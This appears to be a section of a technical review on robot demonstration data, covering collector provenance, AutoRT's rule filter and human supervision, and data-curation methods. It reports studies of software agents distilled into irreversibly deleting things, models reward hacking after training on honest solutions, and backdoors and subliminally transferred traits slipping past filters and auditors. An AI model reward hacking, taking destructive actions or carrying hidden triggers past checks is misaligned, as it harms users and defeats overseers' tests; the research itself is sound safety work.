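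Robots that run the same policy share its faults, whether people or machines recorded the demonstrations. Automated collection makes it easier for one collector's behavior to dominate the data. AutoRT, a system that Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind, used language models to assign tasks to a fleet of robots in offices and kitchens. Its three collectors were human operators, a hand-written program that picks up objects, and RT-2, a learned policy.

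| Collector | Episodes | Success rate | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 73,293 | 21% | about 15,400 |
| Human operators | 3,060 | 82% | about 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | about 44 |

The hand-written program produced 86% of the successful demonstrations, although it succeeded far less often than people did. If it always closed the gripper too hard, all of those demonstrations would contain that fault.

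Robots that run the same policy share its faults, so they can all fail together. Suppose each of a hundred robots in a warehouse has a 1% chance of carrying a serious fault. If the faults are independent, one robot has it on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all the robots run the same policy, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that they all do, which could stop the whole warehouse at once.

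A shared fault is also easier to repair, because the first robot's failure reveals the problem for all of them and one retrained policy fixes it everywhere. This works well for faults that appear in one robot at a time, but less well if a single event, such as a new kind of packaging, triggers the fault in every robot on the same day, or if the damage appears only later, as with parts that crack after delivery. The case for this risk rests on an argument about correlation, though the AutoRT figures show that one collector can supply most of the data.

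### Assisted success

An assistant can also hide what the learner is unable to do. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate when it works alone, and let $r$ be the share of its failures that the assistant rescues. The measured success rate is then

$$p+(1-p)\,r$$

If the assistant rescues 90% of failures, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time on its own scores 95% with the assistant, and one that succeeds 80% of the time on its own scores 98%. The assistant reduces a difference of 30 percentage points to three, which a test of ordinary size would not detect.

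The lunar-lander network showed this in simulation, where it depended on its safety filter in the narrow gap. The combined score is right for an owner who never switches the assistant off, but it isn't evidence that the robot is ready to work alone.

Gao and colleagues treat autonomy, meaning how much a robot depends on human help, as a separate measure from task performance, robustness and safety. They warn that reducing interventions can make a robot less safe if it needed the help. A laboratory that reports a falling number of takeovers should therefore also report what happened in the attempts where nobody stepped in.

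### Tampered data

Someone who can add or alter demonstrations may be able to make the trained policy misbehave only when a particular cue appears. Ordinary tests won't reveal the misbehaviour unless they happen to include the cue.

Automated collection gives an attacker more ways to tamper with data, since altering the collecting policy or the success detector changes the data without anyone editing a recording. Fewer people also watch the recordings. Human operators can tamper with data as well, and an attacker needs access to the laboratory's systems whether collection is manual or automated.

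The evidence comes from language models. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviours persisted through standard safety training. A robot policy is also a network trained on recorded examples, so there is good reason to expect the same weakness. However, a cue that triggers the behaviour must stay visible to a camera in changing light and from different angles, which makes some attacks harder than they are in text.

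### Robots collecting in offices

A robot can also cause harm while it is still collecting data. Ahn and colleagues ran AutoRT for seven months in four office buildings with people moving around in them. They used 53 robots in all, more than 20 of them at once at the busiest times, and recorded 77,000 episodes. Each episode went as follows:

1. The robot drove to a place with objects in it, and a vision-language model described the scene in words.
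2. A language model read the description and proposed tasks.
3. A second prompt asked a language model to reject unsuitable tasks and to assign each of the others to a collector.
4. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

Both language-model steps included a list of rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. It begins with a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The researchers dropped the clause about harm through inaction because they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. They also ranked self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot. Other rules ban tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, or that require two arms or lifting anything heavier than a book.

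In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable, and the filter rejected 17 of them. Filtering raised the share of suitable tasks only from 88% to 93%. All 14 tasks the filter missed were meant for human operators, who refused them. Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to their request for especially varied tasks for these operators.

They also set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. The table shows how many proposed tasks were safe and feasible.

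| Prompt for proposing tasks | Before filtering | After a filter with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 |
| No rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 |
| With the rules | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 |

The rules helped, but even with them in both prompts, one in six accepted tasks was unsuitable, and the filter discarded ten suitable ones. The samples were small and the scenes were designed to be difficult, so these results can't be used to estimate error rates in an ordinary office.

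Written rules have two weaknesses that a better prompt can't fix. The language model receives only a description of the scene, so if the description leaves out a knife, the model can't apply the rule about sharp objects to it. Ahn and colleagues list such perception errors among the system's limitations. The rules also cover only which task the robot does, not how it moves. The task "pick up the sponge" breaks no rule, but the arm may still knock a glass off the table while reaching for the sponge.

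AutoRT was much less autonomous than its name suggests, because it relied on physical limits and people to make up for these gaps. A robot stopped if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold, and anyone could press an emergency stop button. The robots had to stay within set areas. Supervisors removed dangerous objects in advance, and at least one person had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier enclosed the workspace. One person usually watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

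Ahn and colleagues state that prompting cannot guarantee that a model follows instructions, and conclude that some human supervision is necessary. Their results show that unsuitable tasks get past a written filter. Concluding that a less closely watched fleet would hurt someone requires a small inference beyond those results.

Later systems for autonomous collection have often relied on tighter physical limits instead. Hausdörfer and colleagues' LEGO robot made random moves inside a small sphere, with no tasks for a language model to judge. Such a limit is much easier to check than a constitution, but it restricts the robot to one task at one bench. The six-hour run in *Find Something You Can't Do* was more open-ended, but people still had to step in.

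### Number sequences that pass on a love of cats

All the risks so far involve behaviour that someone could find in the recordings if they looked hard enough. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can also pass on traits through data with no visible trace of them, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with the following design:

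1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

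Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 such answers. For wolves, the share of the student's responses that mentioned the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% under the best setting with the model's default instructions.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a base model, and so started from the same trained weights. A network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows why this might matter. Both weights start at 0, the network's answer to a number task is $u+v$, and its preference for cats is $u$. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises $u$ to 1, so its number answer also becomes 1. A student that starts from the same weights then learns to answer 1 by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The two weights affect the error equally, so both rise to one half. The student now has half of the teacher's preference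 for cats, although none of its training examples involved cats.

In a student with a different base model, the liking for cats might be $u-v$. Training on the same numbers still raises both weights to one half, so the liking stays at 0.

The general version applies to small changes. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by $\Delta$, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training inputs, the student's first step under squared error is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

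$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

so the student can move towards the teacher but not away from it, whatever the training data are about.

### How robust the effect is

Recent studies have reached different conclusions about when this happens. Nief and colleagues consider it an artefact of LoRA, a training method that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A student trained with the default instructions mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of responses when tested without them.

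In the experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), neither condition was necessary. The effect occurred without LoRA, and the teacher and student did not need to share initial weights, training text, size or architecture. The experiments used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, so the results may not transfer directly.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) supports the shared-base condition and shows that a teacher can transfer more than preferences to a student. A teacher that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student from the same base model by 16.8 percentage points. In a variant that trained only part of each network, accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with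 9.3% for its control. The paper also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a cue, so subliminal learning is relevant to tampering.

A biased judge may have a similar effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, each scored by another language model. The student still picked up a hidden trait of the judge, and this transfer stopped when the researchers removed the differences between different judges' scores. Robot laboratories that use a vision-language model as a success detector also train on a model's judgements, although an accept-or-reject decision carries less information than a detailed score.

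### Software agents that learned to delete

The experiment by Dang and colleagues is closer to imitation learning because its data are records of an agent's actions. They trained a language model, the teacher, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the correct response, such as removing an account that posts spam. The teacher then worked on 400 harmless tasks, like listing directories and writing reports. A program discarded every record that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns such as "delete", "remove" and "wipe", and the student trained on the rest.

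Dang and colleagues then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action like archiving. The student chose the destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In another test, where the agents could look things up and their commands took effect, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

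Some of the rise in the first test was a general effect of training on a teacher's records, rather than an effect of the deletion bias. The researchers found this by training a student on the records of a control teacher, which had been trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The general effect vanished once the agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the deletion bias remained.

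The size of the effect is uncertain, as three repetitions of the main experiment gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. An earlier evaluation on only 20 tasks suggested larger effects. On TerminalBench, a more realistic set of tasks, the corresponding figures for a different unsafe habit were 7.7% and 0%. All the students trained with LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' objection applies here too. However, the pairs included a Llama teacher with a student from another model family, Qwen, and the average student exceeded its baseline in every configuration.

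The number of records the filter removed may have been a clue to the bias. In the three repetitions, it kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the biased teacher's 400 records, but at least 397 of each control teacher's. The surviving records are an unusual selection, and Dang and colleagues warn that an auditor who checks them one at a time can miss a pattern that exists only in the whole set. A language-model auditor didn't prevent the transfer either. Robot data could have the same problem if a filter removes most of the attempts at a certain kind of task.

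The study shows that, in software agents, a fault can get past an acceptance test and into the learner. It also shows that the choice of evaluation tasks affects whether the fault is detected. The bias was obvious on tasks that offered a choice between deleting and archiving, but a test using only the harmless training tasks would probably have missed it.

### Correct results, suspicious reasoning

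In the 2025 experiment *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, training increased reward hacking even though every training example had a correct outcome. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, wrote code for problems that each came with one incorrect test. A hack would add a special case to pass that test, which a correct solution would fail.

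The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checking many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking from these examples and trained the model on them. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in the training examples, hacking decreased.

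The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of these texts and stated an intention to pass them in 32%, although the solutions contained no hacks. The student learned to think about passing tests, and on new problems this sometimes led it to hack them.

The effect depended on how much the model hacked before training. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, though, the students trained without the instruction hacked more than those trained with it. The researchers agreed with readers that it would be valuable to also train on the code without the reasoning, to test whether the code causes any of the effect. They are also almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models hack today.

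### What would have to hold for robots

The claim that traits can pass to robot policies through clean-looking data rests on analogy. Subliminal learning does not seem to require language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) studies it in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where the student trains on random noise and copies teacher outputs that have no assigned meaning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examines a vision-language model, the kind of network many robot policies are now built on. Its students moved about a quarter of the way along the internal change that the teacher's instruction had caused.

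A robot laboratory would first need a collector and a learner with closely related weights. A pretrained policy that trains on its own successes, like the one in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, meets this condition. Human operators don't, and a hand-written program or a network trained from scratch with new random weights probably doesn't either.

The trait would also have to leave a trace in the recorded actions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, so it seems to depend on exact details. A log of the policy's own commands preserves these details, but a log of the positions the arm reached may not, because the controller, friction and contact all alter the movement. Smoothing or resampling the commands might also remove the signal. The context favours transfer more in robots than in chatbots,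 because a robot usually sees the same kind of image and instruction in training and at work, while a chatbot's instructions vary.

The hacking result depends on different conditions. A policy that writes a plan in words before it moves could learn bad intentions from plans that it didn't carry out. Other policies could learn a bad method only if the recorded movements contained the start of it. Suppose a laboratory tells its collector to insert a peg quickly, by force if necessary, and then stores the successful gentle attempts under the instruction "insert the peg". Some of these attempts may begin with a hard push that the robot breaks off. The final state is correct and the peak force may be acceptable, but the learner now starts with a push, and on a tighter hole it may not stop in time.

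Researchers could test for subliminal transfer with a design like Dang and colleagues'. They would train one copy of a policy to open doors with too much force and another to open them gently, then have both collect demonstrations of wiping a table. After removing every recording with unusual forces, they would train fresh copies on each dataset and measure how hard the new policies push on a door. Repeating the test with a learner from a different base model would show whether the transfer depends on shared weights.

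## Selecting, weighting and documenting demonstrations of mixed origin

A laboratory can give corrections extra weight, choose between commands and executed actions, or trace a fault to one collector only if each demonstration includes a provenance record of who did what. Gao and colleagues recommend separating the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed stretches in records of interventions. The provenance record should also include what triggered each takeover, which actions each party proposed, which action the robot executed, and how the attempt ended.

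### One peg insertion, field by field

In a variant of the earlier example, the policy again lands the peg on the rim at step 240 and the operator takes over for 30 steps, but an assistant now helps the operator. At step 255 the peg is clear of the rim but still 1 mm right of centre. The operator commands 2 mm left, the assistant adds 1 mm right, and the robot moves 1 mm left. The policy is still running in the background and proposes moving 2 mm straight down.

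| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled each step | Policy to step 240, operator with assistant to step 270, policy to the end | Did the policy succeed by itself? |
| What each party proposed (step 255) | Operator: 2 mm left. Assistant: 1 mm right. Policy: 2 mm down | Would the operator have missed without the assistant? Would the policy have jammed the peg again? |
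| What the robot executed (step 255) | Target and measured motion both 1 mm left | Which movement led to the next camera image? |
| Why control changed hands | Peg stuck on the rim; later, peg centred | Was the operator trying to insert the peg or only to protect it? |
| How the attempt ended | Peg at the bottom, peak force 12 newtons, stopped by the success detector | Did the peg go in gently, or did someone stop the attempt? |

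The reason for a takeover is easy to leave out, but it matters because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a protective withdrawal and a recovery teach different things. If the operator lifted a peg only to keep it from breaking, the lift shows the learner how to retreat but not how to insert the peg.

The human command and the reason for the takeover are the fields to save first, because nobody can recompute them later. If engineers kept the exact version of the assistant, they can recompute its output from the stored observations and the operator's command. They can do the same for the policy, unless it picks its actions at random.

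*I3L* (2026) describes a working format for robots that move around while handling objects. It stores the policy's proposals next to the executed commands and gives every step one of four labels: original demonstration, active intervention, one of the 15 frames before a takeover, or autonomous execution. Either an operator or a scripted program can take over, but the labels don't distinguish between them, so a laboratory that used both would need another field.

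Records also have to connect attempts to the policies trained on them. *RoboLineage* (2026) stores the robot's profile, the task definition and the collection method, then links each recording to its reviews, the decision to admit it and the fixed dataset it went into. If a laboratory discovers that a collector pressed too hard for a month, it can use these links to find every affected policy.

### Influence on success

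Knowing where a demonstration came from doesn't settle whether to train on it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much each demonstration changes the trained policy's chance of success:

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it make a set of attempts. A success has a return $R$ of 1 and a failure a return of −1.
2. For each action in those attempts, they estimate how much more likely the policy would have been to take it if a given demonstration had counted for more in training.
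3. They add up these effects within each attempt, multiply the sum by the attempt's return, and average over the attempts.

The effect in step 2 is an influence function. For a step $(s,a)$ of the demonstration and a step $(s',a')$ of the attempt, it is

$$\Psi_a=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell$ approximates how the weights would shift if the demonstration step counted for slightly more. The remaining factor converts that shift into a change in the log probability of $a'$. This makes it possible to score every demonstration without retraining the policy once for each.

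Suppose a policy succeeds in six attempts out of ten. Demonstration A has a summed effect of 0.2 on each success and 0.1 on each failure, so its score is $(6\times0.2-4\times0.1)/10=0.08$. Demonstration B has a summed effect of 0.1 on each success and 0.3 on each failure, so its score is −0.06. The laboratory keeps A and drops B, although both completed the task.

Agia and colleagues used 100 attempts per simulated task and 25 per real one. The benefit varied greatly between tasks. On robomimic's Lift task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The method ranks demonstrations but doesn't determine how many to keep.

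In one real-world test of CUPID, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and put it down. The team then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the success rate was between 84% and 88%. The attempts used to score the demonstrations already involved the altered bin, so the result shows that CUPID can adapt a dataset to a known problem but doesn't show that it can anticipate one.

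These experiments didn't compare human with machine collectors. The simulated datasets came from several people of different skill, and the real ones contrasted good and poor execution or rival strategies. The formula favours neither origin, but the score depends on which situations come up in the attempts used to score the policy. If the peg never jams in those attempts, a demonstration of freeing a jammed peg will appear to contribute little.

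### Mutual information

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations without running a policy at all. Their method, DemInf, uses the mutual information between states and actions,

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions over the whole dataset and $H(A\mid S)$ is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Suppose the peg is left of the hole half the time and right of it otherwise. An operator who always moves it towards the hole produces 1 bit of mutual information. An operator who picks a direction at random produces none, and neither does one who always moves right. The measure therefore requires predictable actions but doesn't give a high score to a robot that does the same thing everywhere.

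DemInf first compresses states and actions into short lists of numbers. For each step $i$, it finds the distance to the $k$-th most similar step, counting a step as similar only if both its state and its action are close. It then counts how many states, $n_s$, and how many actions, $n_a$, lie within that distance when considered separately. Apart from constants, the step's score is

$$-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$$

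where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. If many similar states have different actions, the search has to go further to find $k$ matching pairs, $n_s$ rises, and the score falls. The score of a demonstration is the average over its steps.

On robomimic's Can task, policies trained on DemInf's selection did over 10% better than those trained on all 300 human demonstrations. On Square, DemInf was the only method tested that improved on training with all the demonstrations. On a real task of putting a pen in a cup, where half the demonstrations were deliberately poor, policies trained on all of them did slightly better than those trained on the half that DemInf kept. Hejna and colleagues suspect that this harder task needed the extra images even if the movements were bad.

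One test of DemInf used data of mixed origin, adding 700 successful rollouts from a diffusion policy to the 300 human demonstrations of Square. DemInf still worked well on the larger set. But you can't tell from policy success alone how many of the human demonstrations the filter kept, which matters if the human data contain something the rollouts lack.

### Learned judgements of success and progress

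*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, a method that uses a trained classifier to select demonstrations. A policy first trains on all the demonstrations, and copies saved at different points in training attempt the task. Small networks then learn to predict from the robot's state whether an attempt will succeed. The network that best predicts the outcomes for the last copy of the policy scores every state in every demonstration, and the method discards demonstrations whose average score is below a threshold.

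Chen and colleagues tested Demo-SCORE on mixtures of human and machine data. Their six versions of the Square dataset combined 100 or 200 demonstrations by a skilled person with 20 to 400 by scripted controllers. All the demonstrations succeeded, but the controllers gripped the nut in different places than the person did and dropped it onto the peg.

| Training data on Square | Average success |
|---|---|
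| All demonstrations | 79.9% |
| All demonstrations plus successful rollouts | 88.2% |
| All demonstrations and rollouts, labelled by outcome | 87.1% |
| Demonstrations kept by Demo-SCORE | 94.4% |

Demo-SCORE still reached a 92.0% success rate with classifiers trained on only ten attempts per saved copy. Without the check against another copy's attempts, success fell to 88.5% because the classifier had overfit to one copy. On four real tasks with human demonstrations, the method raised success by almost 30 percentage points on average.

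This is good evidence that a filter can handle mixed origins if the human and the machine use visibly different strategies. Filtering is harder under shared control. An assistant that shifts the peg by 1 mm leaves the arm in almost the same position as an unaided operator would, so a classifier that receives only the arm's position has little information for telling the two apart.

*SCIZOR* (2025) filters single steps instead of whole demonstrations. One network estimates progress on the task, and the program deletes steps that don't advance it. Another module deletes near-duplicates. The steps deleted for lack of progress were mostly slow motion, failed manipulation and pauses.

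### How consistency can count against a recovery

A scripted controller or a steady assistant produces much more regular actions than a person does, so any score that rises with consistency will tend to favour data from these systems. This may not hold for rollouts from a half-trained policy, which may be less regular. In human demonstrations, recoveries are most at risk of low scores because they are rare and people carry them out in different ways.

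A state-action pair contributes $\log_2\big(p(a\mid s)/p(a)\big)$ to mutual information. Suppose the peg is slightly off centre, and in images of this kind 95% of recorded steps continue downwards while 5% lift the peg to search for the hole. Over the whole dataset, half of all steps go down and 5% lift. Continuing down then contributes $\log_2(0.95/0.5)=0.93$ bits, and lifting contributes $\log_2(0.05/0.05)=0$. If 30 of a demonstration's 300 steps are lifts of this kind and the rest average 0.93 bits, the demonstration scores 0.83. This is only slightly lower, but a filter selects by rank. If the machine's demonstrations all score 0.93 and make up half the dataset, a laboratory that keeps the higher-scoring half will discard this demonstration and the recovery it contains.

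Mutual information doesn't penalise rarity in itself. If the camera clearly shows the jam and operators always respond by lifting, each lift contributes $\log_2(1/0.05)=4.3$ bits, a very high score. DemInf can still underestimate this when there are few examples. With $k=5$ and only three similar recoveries in the dataset, the search for matching steps has to include unrelated ones, which lowers the score.

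The recycling-bin task gives some direct evidence of the harm. DemInf gave lower scores to the demonstrations that picked the bin up, because they varied more, and policies trained on its selection kept sliding the bin and failing. This result concerns a choice between two strategies, so applying it to human recoveries in machine data is an inference. In the gear-meshing study, however, favouring consistency was right, as novices' recoveries seemed to hurt more than help.

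Other tools can make the same mistake for different reasons. A classifier like Demo-SCORE's will probably associate a peg on the rim with failure, since most attempts that reach that state fail, and give a low score to the one demonstration that recovers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Demo-SCORE may reduce the range of states the policy can handle, and recommend it only for the final stage of training. A progress estimate can penalise backing away from the hole, although that may be the only way to get the peg in. Removing duplicates should have the opposite effect, since it would remove the most from repetitive machine data.

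As a simple protection, a laboratory can use provenance records to rank demonstrations separately for each kind of collector and to exempt steps labelled as interventions from filtering until someone has reviewed them. It can also check how filtering changes the variety of paths by comparing geometric entropy before and after. Luo and colleagues found that this measure settles after 50 to 100 successful demonstrations, so even a modest dataset is large enough for the comparison. But the measure excludes movements in contact, so it won't detect the loss of a recovery at the rim.

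### Labelling instead of discarding

A filter has to accept or reject, while a label lets the learner see bad actions without copying them. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, introduces a model trained this way on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own experience. The method is called RECAP. A value function, trained alongside the policy, estimates how well things are likely to go from each state. The advantage $A_t$ of an action is how much better it is than that estimate. RECAP reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no indicator,

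$$I_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A_t>\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and gives it to the policy as an extra input. When the robot is at work, the indicator is set to 1, which asks for the kind of action that did better than expected.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the policy:

$$p(a\mid o,I=1)\propto p(a\mid o)\,P(I=1\mid o,a)$$

Suppose the data contain 100 steps with the peg on the rim. The robot presses down in 80 of them and lifts and searches in the other 20. The indicator is positive for 10% of the pressing steps and 75% of the lifting steps, which gives 8 positive examples of pressing and 15 of lifting. An ordinary cloned policy lifts in 20% of such cases, while one conditioned on a positive indicator lifts in 65% (15 of 23). Conditioning can thus make a rare recovery more frequent without removing the common mistake from the data.

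The outcome labels in Chen and colleagues' comparison did worse than discarding (87.1% against 94.4%), but this is weak evidence against RECAP. Those labels covered whole attempts, and every demonstration had succeeded, so reliable and unreliable demonstrations carried the same label. RECAP's advantage labels can differ between steps of the same successful attempt.

A wrong value estimate produces wrong labels, and estimates are least reliable in rare states. The indicator also covers only what the reward measures, so every step of pushing a door open with 120 newtons may get a positive label if the reward doesn't measure force. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* warns about a technique from earlier work, which set $\epsilon$ to zero and amplified the effect of the indicator at test time. Too much amplification can drive actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot's behaviour aggressive.

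### Testing without the assistant

Selection scores and training labels are predictions about how useful a demonstration will be. To check these predictions, a laboratory has to test the learner without the assistant, from starting states that don't depend on what the collector could do.

Suppose a policy alone inserts the peg in 90% of attempts from the near half of the table and 30% from the far half. 80% of the accepted demonstrations start with the peg in the near half, but in deployment it will be in either half equally often. The assistant rescues 80% of the policy's failures.

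| | Starting states as in the accepted data | Starting states as at work |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 96% | 92% |
| Without the assistant | 78% | 60% |

The difference between the columns measures how much the collector's easy cases inflate the policy's success rate, and it shrinks from 18 points to four when the assistant is on. Distinguishing 78% from 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 100 trials in each condition, whereas Agia's and Chen's teams ran 25 or 30 per policy on real robots.

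The laboratory should draw the starting states before collection begins, from the positions the robot will encounter in use, and use the same list for every policy it compares. The list should include a few awkward cases, such as a peg already resting on the rim. CUPID and Demo-SCORE both use the outcomes of test attempts to choose the data, so the final test needs starting states that were not used to make that choice.

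Gao and colleagues recommend counting a test attempt as assisted if a person steps in, even if the policy then finishes the task. If switching off a safety filter would be too dangerous, engineers can set the filter to stop the robot instead of correcting its actions, and count every stop as a failure.
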